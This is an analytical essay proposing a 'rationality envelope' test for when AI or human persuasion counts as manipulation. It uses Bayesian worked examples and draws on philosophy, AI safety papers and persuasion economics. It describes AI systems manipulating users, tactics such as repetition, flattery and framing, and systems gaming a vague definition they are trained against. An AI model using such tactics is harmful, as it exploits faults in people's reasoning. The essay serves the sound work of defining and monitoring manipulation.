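# Rationality envelopes: defining AI manipulation by what would move a near-rational listener

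## Manipulation, Bayesian updating and the need to limit the set of listeners

A rationality envelope is a set of listeners who reason well enough, and it is used to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. Suppose a message changes a real person's mind but would not change the mind of anyone in the set. Then it worked through a fault in her reasoning, and on this criterion it manipulated her. Much recent interest in defining manipulation comes from worries about online platforms and AI systems, but the test also applies to human speakers.

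### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Manipulation is supposed to differ from both rational persuasion, which gives a person evidence or reasons to assess, and coercion, which makes the consequences of refusing too severe for the person to consider it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and does not want to use force. He can still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his.

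*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) applies this contrast to AI. It defines a rationally persuasive output as one that provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (shortcuts that use little information), or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on this framework and adds the condition that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's rational scrutiny. This condition is close to a test, but it doesn't specify how good the scrutiny has to be.

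Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that researchers disagree in practice about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. Anyone who wants to monitor a model for manipulative output needs a definition first. Experiments do not supply one, because they generally record how far people's stated agreement with a claim shifts after contact with an AI system. In one that Bengio and colleagues list, with 2,190 participants, a short conversation with a model lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. In another, with 1,242 participants, conversations with AI systems shifted beliefs about trivia answers by 17 points, compared with 9 for human persuaders. Neither AI figure shows whether the model gave people good evidence or played on a weakness.

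Manipulation is most commonly distinguished from other influence by saying that it bypasses reason, but each way of reading that phrase misclassifies some cases. Taken literally, it fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising as they are popularly imagined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it then fits none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya keeps deliberating throughout. A milder reading equates bypassing reason with hidden influence. This fits misdirection well but fits nagging and peer pressure badly, since they are hard to miss. An even looser reading counts any non-rational influence, which includes graphic warnings about smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule and dressing up for a job interview. The looser reading can be repaired by allowing that some emotional appeals are rational, but deciding which ones are is roughly the original problem.

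Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, finds that defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning is both too broad and too narrow, even when bypassing means only the absence of conscious deliberation. The definition is too broad because people accept testimony from credible sources without conscious reasoning, and nobody thinks that all testimony is manipulative. It is too narrow because charm and peer pressure can manipulate a person whose reasoning is fully engaged.

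One response is to define manipulation broadly. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) count a language model's communication as manipulative if the human responds in a way that benefits the model because her deliberation was bypassed, she adopted a faulty mental state, or the model put her under pressure. They concede that this definition may be too broad, since it covers jokes that briefly trigger a false belief and stories that play on the emotions, but they accept this for the sake of safety. Klenk replies that a definition that joins several criteria with "or" risks inheriting the false positives of each.

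Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats it as a cluster of features without a precise boundary. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that a precise definition will capture the everyday concept, but argues that an approximate one is enough for a legal right against the worst forms. AI safety researchers are similarly divided. *how much can value learning be disentangled*, a post on the forum LessWrong, denies that there is any boundary between manipulation and explanation, but allows that extreme manipulation can be identified and ruled out. The post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* calls for a well-defined notion that holds up against specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of a rule but defeats its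 purpose. Such a notion seems necessary wherever developers train a system against the definition, because the system will learn to exploit any vagueness in it. This is the main reason to attempt something as exact as an envelope, even if the everyday concept stays vague.

The idea that manipulation works against reason survives the criticism. Applying it requires a standard of reasoning, and the literature offers many. The envelope uses a fairly narrow one, which concerns how a listener revises her beliefs when she receives a message.

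### Bayes' rule in one example

Bayesian updating is the standard mathematical account of such revision. A listener starts with a prior, the probability she gives a claim before the message. She then asks how many times more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false; this number is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying her prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, from which she can read off her new probability:

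posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A householder thinks there is a 20% chance that her boiler needs replacing, so her prior odds are 1 to 4. A heating engineer who earns commission on new boilers tells her to replace it. She estimates that he would say so 90% of the time if the boiler were failing and 30% of the time if it were sound. These estimates already take his commission into account. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 4 and the new probability is 3/7, or about 43%. If she had thought he would recommend a new boiler whatever the state of the old one, the likelihood ratio would have been 1 and she would have stayed at 20%.

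Now suppose that he repeats the advice several times before he leaves, and that he would have done so just as readily if the boiler were sound. The repetition then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so unlike the first piece of advice it gives her no evidence, and a Bayesian stays at 43%. The householder, worn down, ends at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. She has updated as if the repetition were more than five times as probable with a failing boiler as with a sound one.

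Framing effects have the same structure. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die. If the surgeon's choice of words carries no information of its own, a Bayesian reaches the same beliefs after hearing either sentence. Some evidence suggests that real patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival figure.

### Why the test cannot include every listener

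Bayes' rule describes one ideal listener, and real people routinely depart from it, so it may seem fairer to ask how a message would affect listeners in general. Manipulation would then mean moving a person with a message that would move no listener at all.

Nothing meets that description. The engineer's repetition moved the householder, and she is a listener. The same reasoning applies to every other case, since a message cannot manipulate someone without moving them. Leaving the victim out of the count does not help. As long as the test includes conceivable listeners, it includes a duplicate of her with the same habits of thought, and the message moves the duplicate too.

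Requiring instead that an AI system never wrongly move any conceivable listener fails in the opposite way, because the system could then say almost nothing. Some conceivable listener would hear a weather forecast and conclude that his brother is plotting against him. Silence would not satisfy the rule either, because another listener would read it as a confession, and Kenton and colleagues allow that withholding a signal can deceive.

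Both failures occur because a listener model can be any rule, sensible or not, that specifies what a listener believes or does after each possible message. For any message and any reaction to it, some listener model pairs the two. "Some listener would react this way" is therefore true of every message, and "no listener would react this way" is false of every message, so neither test can distinguish one message from another.

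Restricting the test to people who actually exist changes little. The victim exists, so nothing counts as manipulation under the first version. The second version still forbids nearly everything, because hundreds of millions of people now use AI systems and someone among them will take almost any sentence badly. Even far milder rules can restrict too much. Bengio and colleagues warn that measures against manipulation will probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

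Accepting any message that would move most people is no better, because it would allow any trick that exploits a widespread bias, and those biases are the most worth exploiting. The set of listeners has to be restricted by how well they reason.

A usable set of listeners has to be larger than one perfect Bayesian and much smaller than everybody. No human being has the time or memory to be a perfect Bayesian, so a standard that admitted only that listener would mark ordinary sensible people as faulty. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with a standard suited to the information and computing capacity that real organisms have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a related approach, which keeps formal models of rationality but modifies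 them to allow for severe limits on computation.

### Two versions of the envelope, and their origins

There are two obvious ways to define such a set. The first admits every listener within some distance of Bayesian updating, and that distance is the envelope's width. Suppose the envelope admits listeners who overstate a likelihood ratio by a factor of up to two. They weigh the engineer's first advice correctly and reach 43%. The most suggestible of them then treats the repetition as having a ratio of 2 rather than 1 and arrives at odds of 6 to 4, or 60%. If a new boiler is worth buying only at 75% or more, the repetition persuades the householder to buy one but would persuade nobody in the envelope, so it counts as manipulation. If the envelope admitted sixfold errors, the repetition would not count as manipulation, because the most suggestible listener would reach 82%.

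The second version uses a list of reasoning norms, or stated rules of good reasoning, instead of distance. A norm against counting the same testimony twice would alone exclude the householder's reaction. The idea that manipulation violates norms comes from Robert Noggle, who wrote in 1996 that there are norms or ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulative action tries to make a person fall short of them. Anne Barnhill proposed a similar definition in 2014 and added that the shortfall is typically not in the person's interest.

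Both versions have difficulty with pressure. When Irving threatens to sulk unless Tonya gives in, he tells her something true about the consequences, and an excellent reasoner who values his friendship might give in. Noggle's more recent account could resolve this. It holds that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which would be a failure of reasoning. If he is right, an envelope whose norms cover choices as well as beliefs can identify such pressure as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether his claim will convince people.

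The rationality envelope criterion combines ideas from several published sources, though its name is not an established term. It takes its norms from Noggle and Barnhill and its tolerance for limited reasoners from Simon. There is also a precedent for asking how a whole class of rational people would respond. In 1992, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver tied coercion to incentives so strong that one could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist them. The envelope reverses this pattern, because manipulation moves none of the good reasoners.

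AI researchers have also used comparisons with a reference case. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews proposals that compare how a person changes with how she would have changed without the system. The envelope instead keeps the system's influence and replaces the person with a near-rational listener. Christian Tarsney's idea is closer to the envelope, since it compares people's beliefs and choices with those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions.

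None of these borrowed parts refers to the speaker's motives. That is convenient for AI systems, because it is unclear whether a language model has intentions. Kenton and colleagues also leave intent out of their definition. Klenk would see this as a loss. On his view, an influence is manipulative when someone chose it because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person influenced. He also doubts that anyone can identify manipulation from the words alone, since "you promised to give it to me!" may belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. The envelope can partly account for this, because a listener model may respond to the context as well as the sentence. The deeper disagreement is about motives. If a recommender system tuned purely for engagement happens to show someone a sound argument, and she changes her mind because the argument is sound, that is manipulation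 by Klenk's criterion but not by the envelope.

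## The definition step by step

The test compares one real listener, h*, with every member of an envelope E. All of them start from the same prior for some claim and have the same background information, and all of them then receive the same message m. A listener's movement is her posterior minus her prior. The movement threshold, t, is the smallest movement that counts. The message manipulates h* if it meets two conditions:

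1. movement of h* ≥ t
2. movement of h < t, for every h in E

The test considers the direction of a belief change as well as its size. Suppose a message would lower a Bayesian's belief in a claim from 0.30 to 0.18, but a real person misreads it and their belief rises to 0.80. If only size mattered, the message would pass the test at a threshold of 0.10, because the Bayesian's belief would change by 0.12. When a message lowers someone's belief in a claim, the test applies to the opposite claim.

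The conditions don't list tactics such as flattery or false urgency, and some evidence supports leaving them out. Drawing on 1,035 interactions between people and AI systems, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports that existing frameworks can identify manipulative tactics, but that their results don't correlate with how far people's beliefs shift. It recommends auditing the effect on beliefs instead. The second condition is still needed to separate manipulation from good evidence.

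AI researchers already write down the kind of listener model the test needs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) specifies a listener by the states of the world she considers, her belief about them, the actions open to her and the rewards she expects. She updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Her likelihoods come from her own model of the speaker, which may be wrong. For some calculations the paper uses a naive listener, who assumes that whatever the speaker states about a feature is true with probability 1 − ε. If ε is small, a liar can convince her of almost anything even if she follows Bayes' rule perfectly. If the envelope included her, almost no lie would count as manipulation, so "the same background information" has to include what the real person knows about the speaker.

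The envelope also needs members who are only roughly Bayesian. In *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)*, Massicot and Langbort (2024) study a sender, Alice, who decides how much to disclose to a receiver, Bob. They assume only that Bob's posterior falls somewhere in a set around the Bayesian one, without specifying a faulty rule that he follows. He may make computational errors, for example, or have learned Alice's habits wrongly. In their simplest case, his estimate may differ from the Bayesian one by up to a fixed distance, which is zero for an ordinary Bayesian, and Alice plans for whichever estimate in that range would be worst for her.

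An envelope can use the same construction, except that the worst case is now the member whom the message moves furthest. If that member stays below the threshold, all the others do too, so the second condition requires checking only that one listener.

### A worked example

A shopper believes with probability 0.30 that a water filter removes lead, and she will buy it if that probability reaches 0.50. The receiver in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) similarly acts only when her belief passes a fixed level. A salesman mentions a satisfied customer and then spends ten minutes praising the shopper's judgment. He is twice as likely to give this whole pitch if the filter removes lead as if it doesn't.

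The shopper's prior odds are 3 to 7. A Bayesian doubles them to 6 to 7, a probability of 6/13, or about 0.46, and doesn't buy. The shopper ends at 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, and buys. She has reacted as if the pitch were more than nine times as probable with a working filter as with one that doesn't work.

Now let the envelope contain every listener whose posterior lies within w of the Bayesian one. (A fixed amount of probability is the simplest measure of distance, though not the only one.) The most movable member ends at 0.46 + w. At a width of 0.03 she ends at 0.49 and keeps her money, so nobody in the envelope buys, and the pitch manipulates the shopper. At a width of 0.05 she ends at 0.51 and buys, so it doesn't. The verdict changes at the critical width, the smallest width at which the message moves some member:

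critical width = 0.50 − 6/13 = 1/26 ≈ 0.04

The critical width depends only on the shopper's prior, the strength of the evidence and the level at which she buys. It would still be 0.04 if the pitch had moved her posterior to 0.55 or 0.99. Her posterior matters only for the first condition.

### What a wider envelope changes

A wider envelope includes everyone in a narrower one. If a message moves nobody in the wider envelope, it moves nobody in the narrower one, so widening the envelope can remove cases of manipulation but never add any. A case can therefore be summarised by a single threshold width. The pitch manipulates the shopper at every width below 1/26, but not at 1/26 or above.

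Economists have long scored consumers in a similar way. Sydney Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index, from the early 1970s, measures how far one has to relax the standard of rationality before a person's choices under various budgets fit a coherent set of preferences. The choices rarely fit exactly. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) describes the index as by far the most widely used measure of the degree of rationality in a data set, though it has attracted some criticism. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets an index of 0.95 as meaning that a person wastes up to 5% of each budget through inconsistent choices. It applies the index to several models of choice under uncertainty. As with widening, a model that permits everything another model permits never needs more relaxation than the narrower one.

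The analogy is limited because Afriat's index is a score for a person, while critical width is a score for a message. The shopper's own score would be her distance from the Bayesian answer, 0.80 − 0.46 = 0.34. Once the width reaches 0.34, the envelope includes her, so the pitch moves a member. A message's critical width can therefore never exceed the distance of a person it moved, but it can be far smaller, as it is here. At any width from 0.04 up to 0.34, the shopper reasons worse than the envelope allows but still doesn't count as a victim, because a much milder error would also have been enough to make someone buy.

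No message can therefore manipulate a person whose own reasoning lies inside the envelope. The message would have to move her (the first condition) but no member of the envelope (the second), and she is a member. With a distance envelope, a near-Bayesian response to a message is enough to rule out manipulation by it, even if she reasons poorly about other messages, because the envelope also contains a listener who responds to that message as she does and follows Bayes' rule for every other.

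The width therefore determines who is protected, as well as which messages count. Suppose the width is 0.05 and a salesman discovers that an otherwise careful customer slightly overrates the word of people who flatter her. He flatters her, she ends at 0.51 when she should have ended at 0.46, and she buys. He has deliberately found and used a fault in her reasoning, yet he passes the test. He also passes if he gives the same pitch to the first shopper, who ends at 0.80.

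He would still count as a manipulator under some philosophical definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Joel Rudinow's 1978 proposal that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target, and Rudinow's wording makes no exception for small weaknesses. More recently, Massimo Renzo has argued that manipulation exploits a person's capacity to reason in order to make her respond badly to her reasons. On both views, a nearly rational person can be manipulated. A defender of the envelope can reply that any tolerance for error will excuse some of these cases, and that a standard for human beings needs some tolerance. That is a fair reply, but it means that whoever sets the envelope's width is partly deciding whose weaknesses other people may exploit.

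### Every member or some member

The second condition requires that the message move no member of the envelope. Most of these results would reverse if it required only that the message fail to move *some* member. The two versions agree at a width of zero, because the only member is then a Bayesian with the shopper's prior and information. But under the weaker condition, widening the envelope adds cases of manipulation and never removes them, because a wider envelope is more likely to include someone the message doesn't move.

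Under the new wording, presenting good evidence can count as manipulation. A second salesman shows the shopper a laboratory report with a likelihood ratio of 4. She updates perfectly, to 12/19 or about 0.63, and buys. Under the original wording, this could not count as manipulation for any envelope, since she would belong to all of them. Under the new wording, any envelope wider than about 0.13 contains a stubborn listener who ends just below 0.50, so the salesman counts as manipulating the shopper even though she updated perfectly. If the envelope included even one listener who never changes her mind, every successful persuader would count as a manipulator.

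The choice between "every member" and "some member" determines who needs the agreement of the whole envelope. Under "every member", an accuser needs it to call a message manipulation, while under "some member" the speaker needs it to escape the charge. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) draw a related contrast in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, where a person making a decision has a set of priors instead of one. Choosing option f over option g is "objectively" rational if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior in the set, and she can then convince others that she is right. The choice is "subjectively" rational if f's lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as g's lowest, and then nobody can convince her that she is wrong. Their set contains priors and the envelope contains ways of updating, but unanimity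 is hard to achieve in either.

The first wording will miss some manipulation, and the second will wrongly flag sound arguments as manipulation. The second would probably also make speakers say less. In Massicot and Langbort's model, the further Bob may depart from Bayesian updating, the less information Alice shares with him, which leaves him much worse off. A laboratory report has to pass any sensible test, so "every member" is the better choice for any envelope wide enough to be useful.

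### Three ways to count movement

In the filter example, a test based on whether the shopper decides to buy gives the same verdicts as a fixed threshold of 0.20, because 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Usually the two tests give different verdicts.

With a fixed threshold of 0.10, the Bayesian's own movement of 0.16 is already enough, so the pitch doesn't count as manipulation at any width. Because the satisfied customer was decent evidence, the test misses the flattery that came with it. A threshold of 0.40 raises the critical width to 0.24 and so catches this pitch more easily, but it misses any trick that shifts a person by less than 0.40. A patient speaker could also stay under a threshold by moving someone 0.05 at a time. The test can prevent this if m may stand for a whole conversation. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) likewise counts linguistic output of any length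 as one statement.

A change of decision is closer to what speakers usually want, and it replaces an arbitrary threshold with one set by the listener's own stakes. But the verdict then depends on matters unrelated to her reasoning. If the shop cuts its price until a belief of 0.45 justifies buying, a Bayesian buys too, and the same flattery no longer counts as manipulation. It also doesn't count if the price rises until she needs a belief of 0.85, because the shopper then doesn't buy. A salesman can also raise someone's belief from 0.51 to 0.99 without changing her decision.

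The remaining option is to subtract. A message then counts as manipulation if the real person moves further than the most movable member by at least t. The shopper moves by 0.50 and the most movable member by 0.16 + w, which leaves an excess of 0.34 − w. The three methods give these answers to the question of whether the pitch manipulates the shopper:

| Width | Most movable member ends at | Fixed threshold of 0.10 | Change of decision | Excess of at least 0.10 |
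|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | no | yes | yes (0.34) |
| 0.03 | 0.49 | no | yes | yes (0.31) |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | no | no | yes (0.24) |
| 0.20 | 0.66 | no | no | yes (0.14) |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | no | no | no (0.04) |

Excess movement works best for a mixture of evidence and trickery, because it sets aside the movement that the evidence accounts for and leaves only the rest to explain. But it gives up the simple idea that manipulation moves none of the good reasoners. Widening the envelope still only removes cases of manipulation, and people inside it still have no protection, because no member can move further than the most movable one.

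### Influence that keeps a belief in place

Manipulation sometimes works by preventing a change in belief. Suppose another shopper starts with a probability of 0.80 that the filter works, then reads a test report that is ten times as probable if the filter fails as if it works. A Bayesian would drop to 2/7, or about 0.29. The salesman makes a joke about the sort of people who write such reports. The joke has no bearing on whether the report is accurate, but the shopper laughs, stays at 0.80 and buys the filter. Because her belief did not move, the first condition fails and the definition does not count the joke as manipulation.

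Philosophers of deception have met the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* starts from the traditional view that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief. The most common objection is that a deceiver may cause someone to keep a false belief she already has. In Chisholm and Feehan's 1977 account, she would have given up the belief "but for the act" of the deceiver. They also counted it as deception to make someone lose a true belief or to prevent her from gaining one. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) formalizes Chisholm and Feehan's varieties in a logic of action and belief.

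Comparing final beliefs fixes the test. The members of the envelope get the same prior and the same information as the shopper, including the report, and end within w of 0.29. The shopper ends at 0.80 and buys, which no member would do unless w were at least 0.21. Because everyone starts from the same prior, any difference in final beliefs equals the difference in movement. The excess method therefore flags the joke without any change, provided that it counts a fall as negative movement. The Bayesian moves by −0.51 and the shopper by 0.

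Final beliefs alone would blame the salesman for too much, however. If the shopper never believes test reports, she would have stayed at 0.80 without the joke. Chisholm and Feehan's "but for the act" suggests the missing condition, and the repaired definition has two parts:

1. After m, h* ends at least t beyond every member of E.
2. If nobody had received m, that gap would have been smaller by at least t.

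Tarsney proposes a similar comparison for evaluating AI systems. Evaluators would record people's baseline beliefs or choices, those they have after seeing a system's output, and those they endorse under semi-ideal conditions. In these conditions, a person has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think, but Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well. The envelope instead improves her reasoning and leaves her information unchanged.

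Tarsney's measure and the envelope also give different results when a pitch overshoots. Suppose a shopper at 0.30 would endorse 0.46 under semi-ideal conditions, and a pitch takes her to 0.60. She was 0.16 too low and is now 0.14 too high, so by Tarsney's measure the pitch has brought her slightly closer and doesn't deceive her. (Tarsney reserves "manipulative" for effects on choices.) If a Bayesian listener would also end up at 0.46 after the pitch, an envelope of zero width with an excess threshold of 0.10 counts the pitch as manipulation. The envelope's result seems better here, because the shopper's earlier caution doesn't justify the extra 0.14.

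The repair covers only information that the person already has. If the salesman had hidden the test report, the members of the envelope would not have seen it either, and they would have stayed at 0.80 with her. Some philosophers would accept that result, because they hold that hiding part of a newspaper to keep someone from learning of a distant earthquake leaves her ignorant but does not deceive her. Anyone who thinks that concealment can be manipulative needs more than a comparison with better reasoners, because better reasoners who lack the same facts make the same mistake.

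## Measuring distance from Bayesian updating

The envelope in the water-filter example included every listener whose posterior probability differed from the Bayesian one by at most a fixed amount. Economists and computer scientists who study imperfect listeners use several other measures of distance. A listener can be close to Bayesian by one measure and far from it by another, so anyone building an envelope has to choose a measure before choosing a width.

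### Any belief near the Bayesian one

Much of this research starts from Bayesian persuasion, a model that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. A sender decides in advance how her messages will depend on the truth. The receiver knows this policy, updates by Bayes' rule and acts. Massicot and Langbort keep this set-up but let the receiver's belief end up anywhere in a set around the Bayesian posterior.

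In their main model Bob estimates quantities, and only his estimates affect what he does. A householder might estimate how many years her boiler has left and what a repair would cost. The "ellipsoidal" version of the set is

Bob's estimate = Bayesian estimate + Cη, where η is any vector of length at most 1

The matrix C stretches a ball of possible errors into an ellipsoid, which is just an interval when there is only one quantity. It could allow the householder to be wrong by three years about the boiler's life but by only £50 about the repair cost. An envelope could use this flexibility, because people judge some things much better than others and a single width would be too strict on hard questions or too lax on easy ones.

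Alice tends to disclose less as the set grows. Suppose she wants Bob to estimate twice the true value of some quantity, and she can tell him either everything or nothing. She tells him everything as long as his error can't exceed about 1.9 standard deviations of the quantity, and beyond that she stays silent. (If she has more options, she can do better than silence by reporting only extreme values.) With several quantities, Massicot and Langbort compute a cautious plan for her, and the number of separate pieces of information in it never rises as the ellipsoid grows without changing shape. But for some payoffs and some shapes of ellipsoid, Alice never stops sending information, however large Bob's errors become, and Massicot and Langbort suspect that no consistent pattern holds outside their special setting.

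Their set protects Alice's plan rather than Bob. She enlarges it when she trusts his reasoning less, and a larger set makes her more careful. In an envelope, a larger set gives the speaker more leeway, because each added listener's reaction could excuse the speaker. A set whose size is prudent for Alice's plan may therefore be far too large to protect the people she talks to.

### Exponents and distortions

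Other researchers do model the error. The economist David Grether proposed the best-known rule in 1980. It puts an exponent on each part of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

When both exponents are 1, the listener follows Bayes' rule. If α is below 1, she gives too little weight to what she believed before, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. She underreacts to the message if β is below 1 and overreacts if it is above 1. Experimenters have estimated both exponents in people, and their estimates bear on the choice of width.

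An envelope can admit everyone whose α is within a of 1 and whose β is within b of 1. Its effect is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are 0 at a probability of 50% and rise by 0.69 whenever the odds double. If a message supports a claim, the most credulous member ends above the Bayesian by

a × |log prior odds| + b × log likelihood ratio

The allowance thus grows as the prior moves further from 50% or the evidence gets stronger, and it is zero when the prior is 50% and the message contains no evidence.

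The engineer's repetition, which wore the householder down from 43% to 80%, had a likelihood ratio of 1, so β has no effect. An α below 1 pulls her belief towards 50% but never past it, and an α above 1 lowers it. No Grether listener reaches the 75% at which a new boiler is worth buying, however far her exponents are from 1, so the repetition counts as manipulation at every width. In an envelope based on gaps in probability, it stops counting as manipulation at a width of about 0.32.

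Grether's rule belongs to a family that de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, call systematic distortions. For a given prior, the listener's belief depends only on the correct Bayesian posterior, as if she computed that posterior and then distorted it by a fixed rule. The family includes conservatism, where the belief falls between the prior and the Bayesian posterior, and various forms of confirmation bias and wishful thinking. An envelope could admit every distortion that never moves a belief more than a given distance from the Bayesian posterior.

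A listener in this family must reach the same posterior after any two messages that would give a Bayesian the same posterior. If a surgeon's choice between "90% survive" and "10% die" carries no information, a patient in the family cannot accept the operation after one sentence and refuse it after the other. A test for whether the change of wording moves anyone in the family would therefore find no one, however wide the envelope is. Under a plain probability limit, a listener may respond differently to the two sentences, as long as each response stays near the Bayesian one.

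De Clippel and Zhang prove that people closer to Bayes' rule are not always harder to exploit. If two different distortions are both invertible, meaning that one can always recover the Bayesian posterior from the distorted one, neither is better for the sender in every persuasion problem. This holds even when one of the two is Bayes' rule itself. The result is less surprising given that the worst receiver for a sender, who never changes her mind, and the best, who believes whatever the sender suggests, are both far from Bayesian. In one of de Clippel and Zhang's applications, a customer biased against a product may do better on average than an unbiased one.

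Distance from Bayes is thus a poor measure of vulnerability, but the envelope doesn't require a good one. Under the "every member" condition, the verdict depends only on the most movable listener, so removing all the stubborn ones wouldn't change it.

### Distances between whole beliefs

A gap of 0.10 in probability can be a small error or a huge one. A listener who should be at 0.50 and ends at 0.60 has the odds wrong by a factor of 1.5. A listener who should put the chance of a side effect at 0.001 and ends at 0.101 has the odds wrong by a factor of about 112. A probability limit treats these two errors alike. With a width of 0.10, a baseless scare story that raises a patient's estimate from 0.1% to 10% doesn't count as manipulation, even though it could easily be enough to make her refuse a vaccine.

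Statisticians often compare beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities and averages it over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no claim, if the listener ends at q and the Bayesian at p, it is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This comes to 0.02 for the listener who ends at 0.60, and to 0.37 for the frightened patient, so a limit of 0.1 would separate them.

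The divergence isn't symmetrical, so averaging over the Bayesian's probabilities instead of the listener's gives a different number. It is also infinite if the listener gives any probability to something the Bayesian has ruled out. For example, a juror who still sees a 1% chance of guilt after conclusive proof of innocence is infinitely far from Bayesian. When the belief is about a quantity, Massicot and Langbort find that the limit such divergences set on Bob's average estimate can depend on how much uncertainty the message leaves, and in some cases there is no limit. The Wasserstein distance works better. It measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one belief into the other. If Bob's belief must stay within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the Bayesian one, his possible estimates exactly fill a ball around the Bayesian estimate.

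Even Euclidean distance, the most familiar kind, has assumptions about reasoning built into it. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) models a person who learns that some possibilities are false and moves to the nearest belief consistent with the news. Which belief is nearest depends on the distance she uses. Suppose she gives three explanations probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and then learns that the third is wrong. A distance of the Kullback–Leibler type takes her to 0.875 and 0.125, which matches Bayes' rule and keeps the first explanation seven times as probable as the second. Euclidean distance divides the lost 0.2 equally and takes her to 0.8 and 0.2. This is the smallest change geometrically, but it makes the first explanation only four times as probable as the second, for no reason. The paper measures distance from prior to posterior, whereas an envelope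 uses the distance from the Bayesian posterior to the listener's, so the result counts against treating any distance as a neutral default but doesn't rule out Euclidean distance.

### Nearly best actions

The measures so far all compare beliefs. Another approach measures how much expected payoff a listener loses through her choice of action. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, study a receiver who may choose any action whose expected payoff, judged by the Bayesian posterior, is within γ of the best available. They show that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a receiver who picks the best action under a posterior within ε of the Bayesian one loses at most 2ε in expected payoff. (For a yes-or-no claim, their distance between posteriors is the gap in probability.) A small loss doesn't imply a nearly Bayesian belief, because a person with an absurd belief can still happen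 to choose the right action.

The main example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow. A judge thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a defendant is guilty, and receives a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A prosecutor always wants a conviction. His best policy is to report "guilty" for all guilty defendants and three in seven innocent ones. Even though the judge knows this policy, a "guilty" report raises her probability of guilt to 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty.

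Now suppose the prosecutor overreaches and accuses half of the innocent. After his report, a Bayesian judge believes the defendant is guilty with probability 6/13, or about 0.46. Acquitting would be correct with probability 7/13, so convicting lowers her chance of being right by 1/13, or about 0.08. Once γ reaches 1/13, the envelope includes judges who convict, and the report no longer counts as manipulation. A judge whom the prosecutor has bullied into near certainty also convicts and gives up the same 1/13, so she enters the envelope at the same value of γ.

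If the envelope is defined by a gap in probability, some people outside it still don't count as victims. The shopper who went from 0.30 to 0.80, for example, didn't count as one at the larger widths. Using nearly best actions instead has an advantage when being moved means changing one's decision, because anyone outside the envelope whom the message moves is then a victim of manipulation.

The drawback of measuring lost payoff is that beliefs no longer matter in themselves. If someone comes to believe a conspiracy theory on which she will never act, she loses no payoff, so even an envelope with γ = 0 includes her. The strictness of the standard also depends on the stakes, so a trick used to sell something cheap is easier to excuse than the same trick used to sell a house. In Massicot and Langbort's setting the two approaches coincide, because accepting a loss within ε of the best is equivalent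 to acting perfectly on an estimate whose error is proportional to the square root of ε. A small tolerance for losses therefore allows much larger errors in the estimate, and cutting the tolerated loss to a hundredth cuts the tolerated error only to a tenth.

Chen and Lin find that this tolerance gives the sender limited power, at least when each action is the only best one in some state of the world. Even if the receiver always errs in the sender's favour, the sender can't do much better than against a perfect reasoner. If the prosecutor could rely on a judge who convicts at 0.45 instead of 0.5, he could raise the conviction rate modestly, from 60% to about 67%. All the additional people convicted would be innocent.

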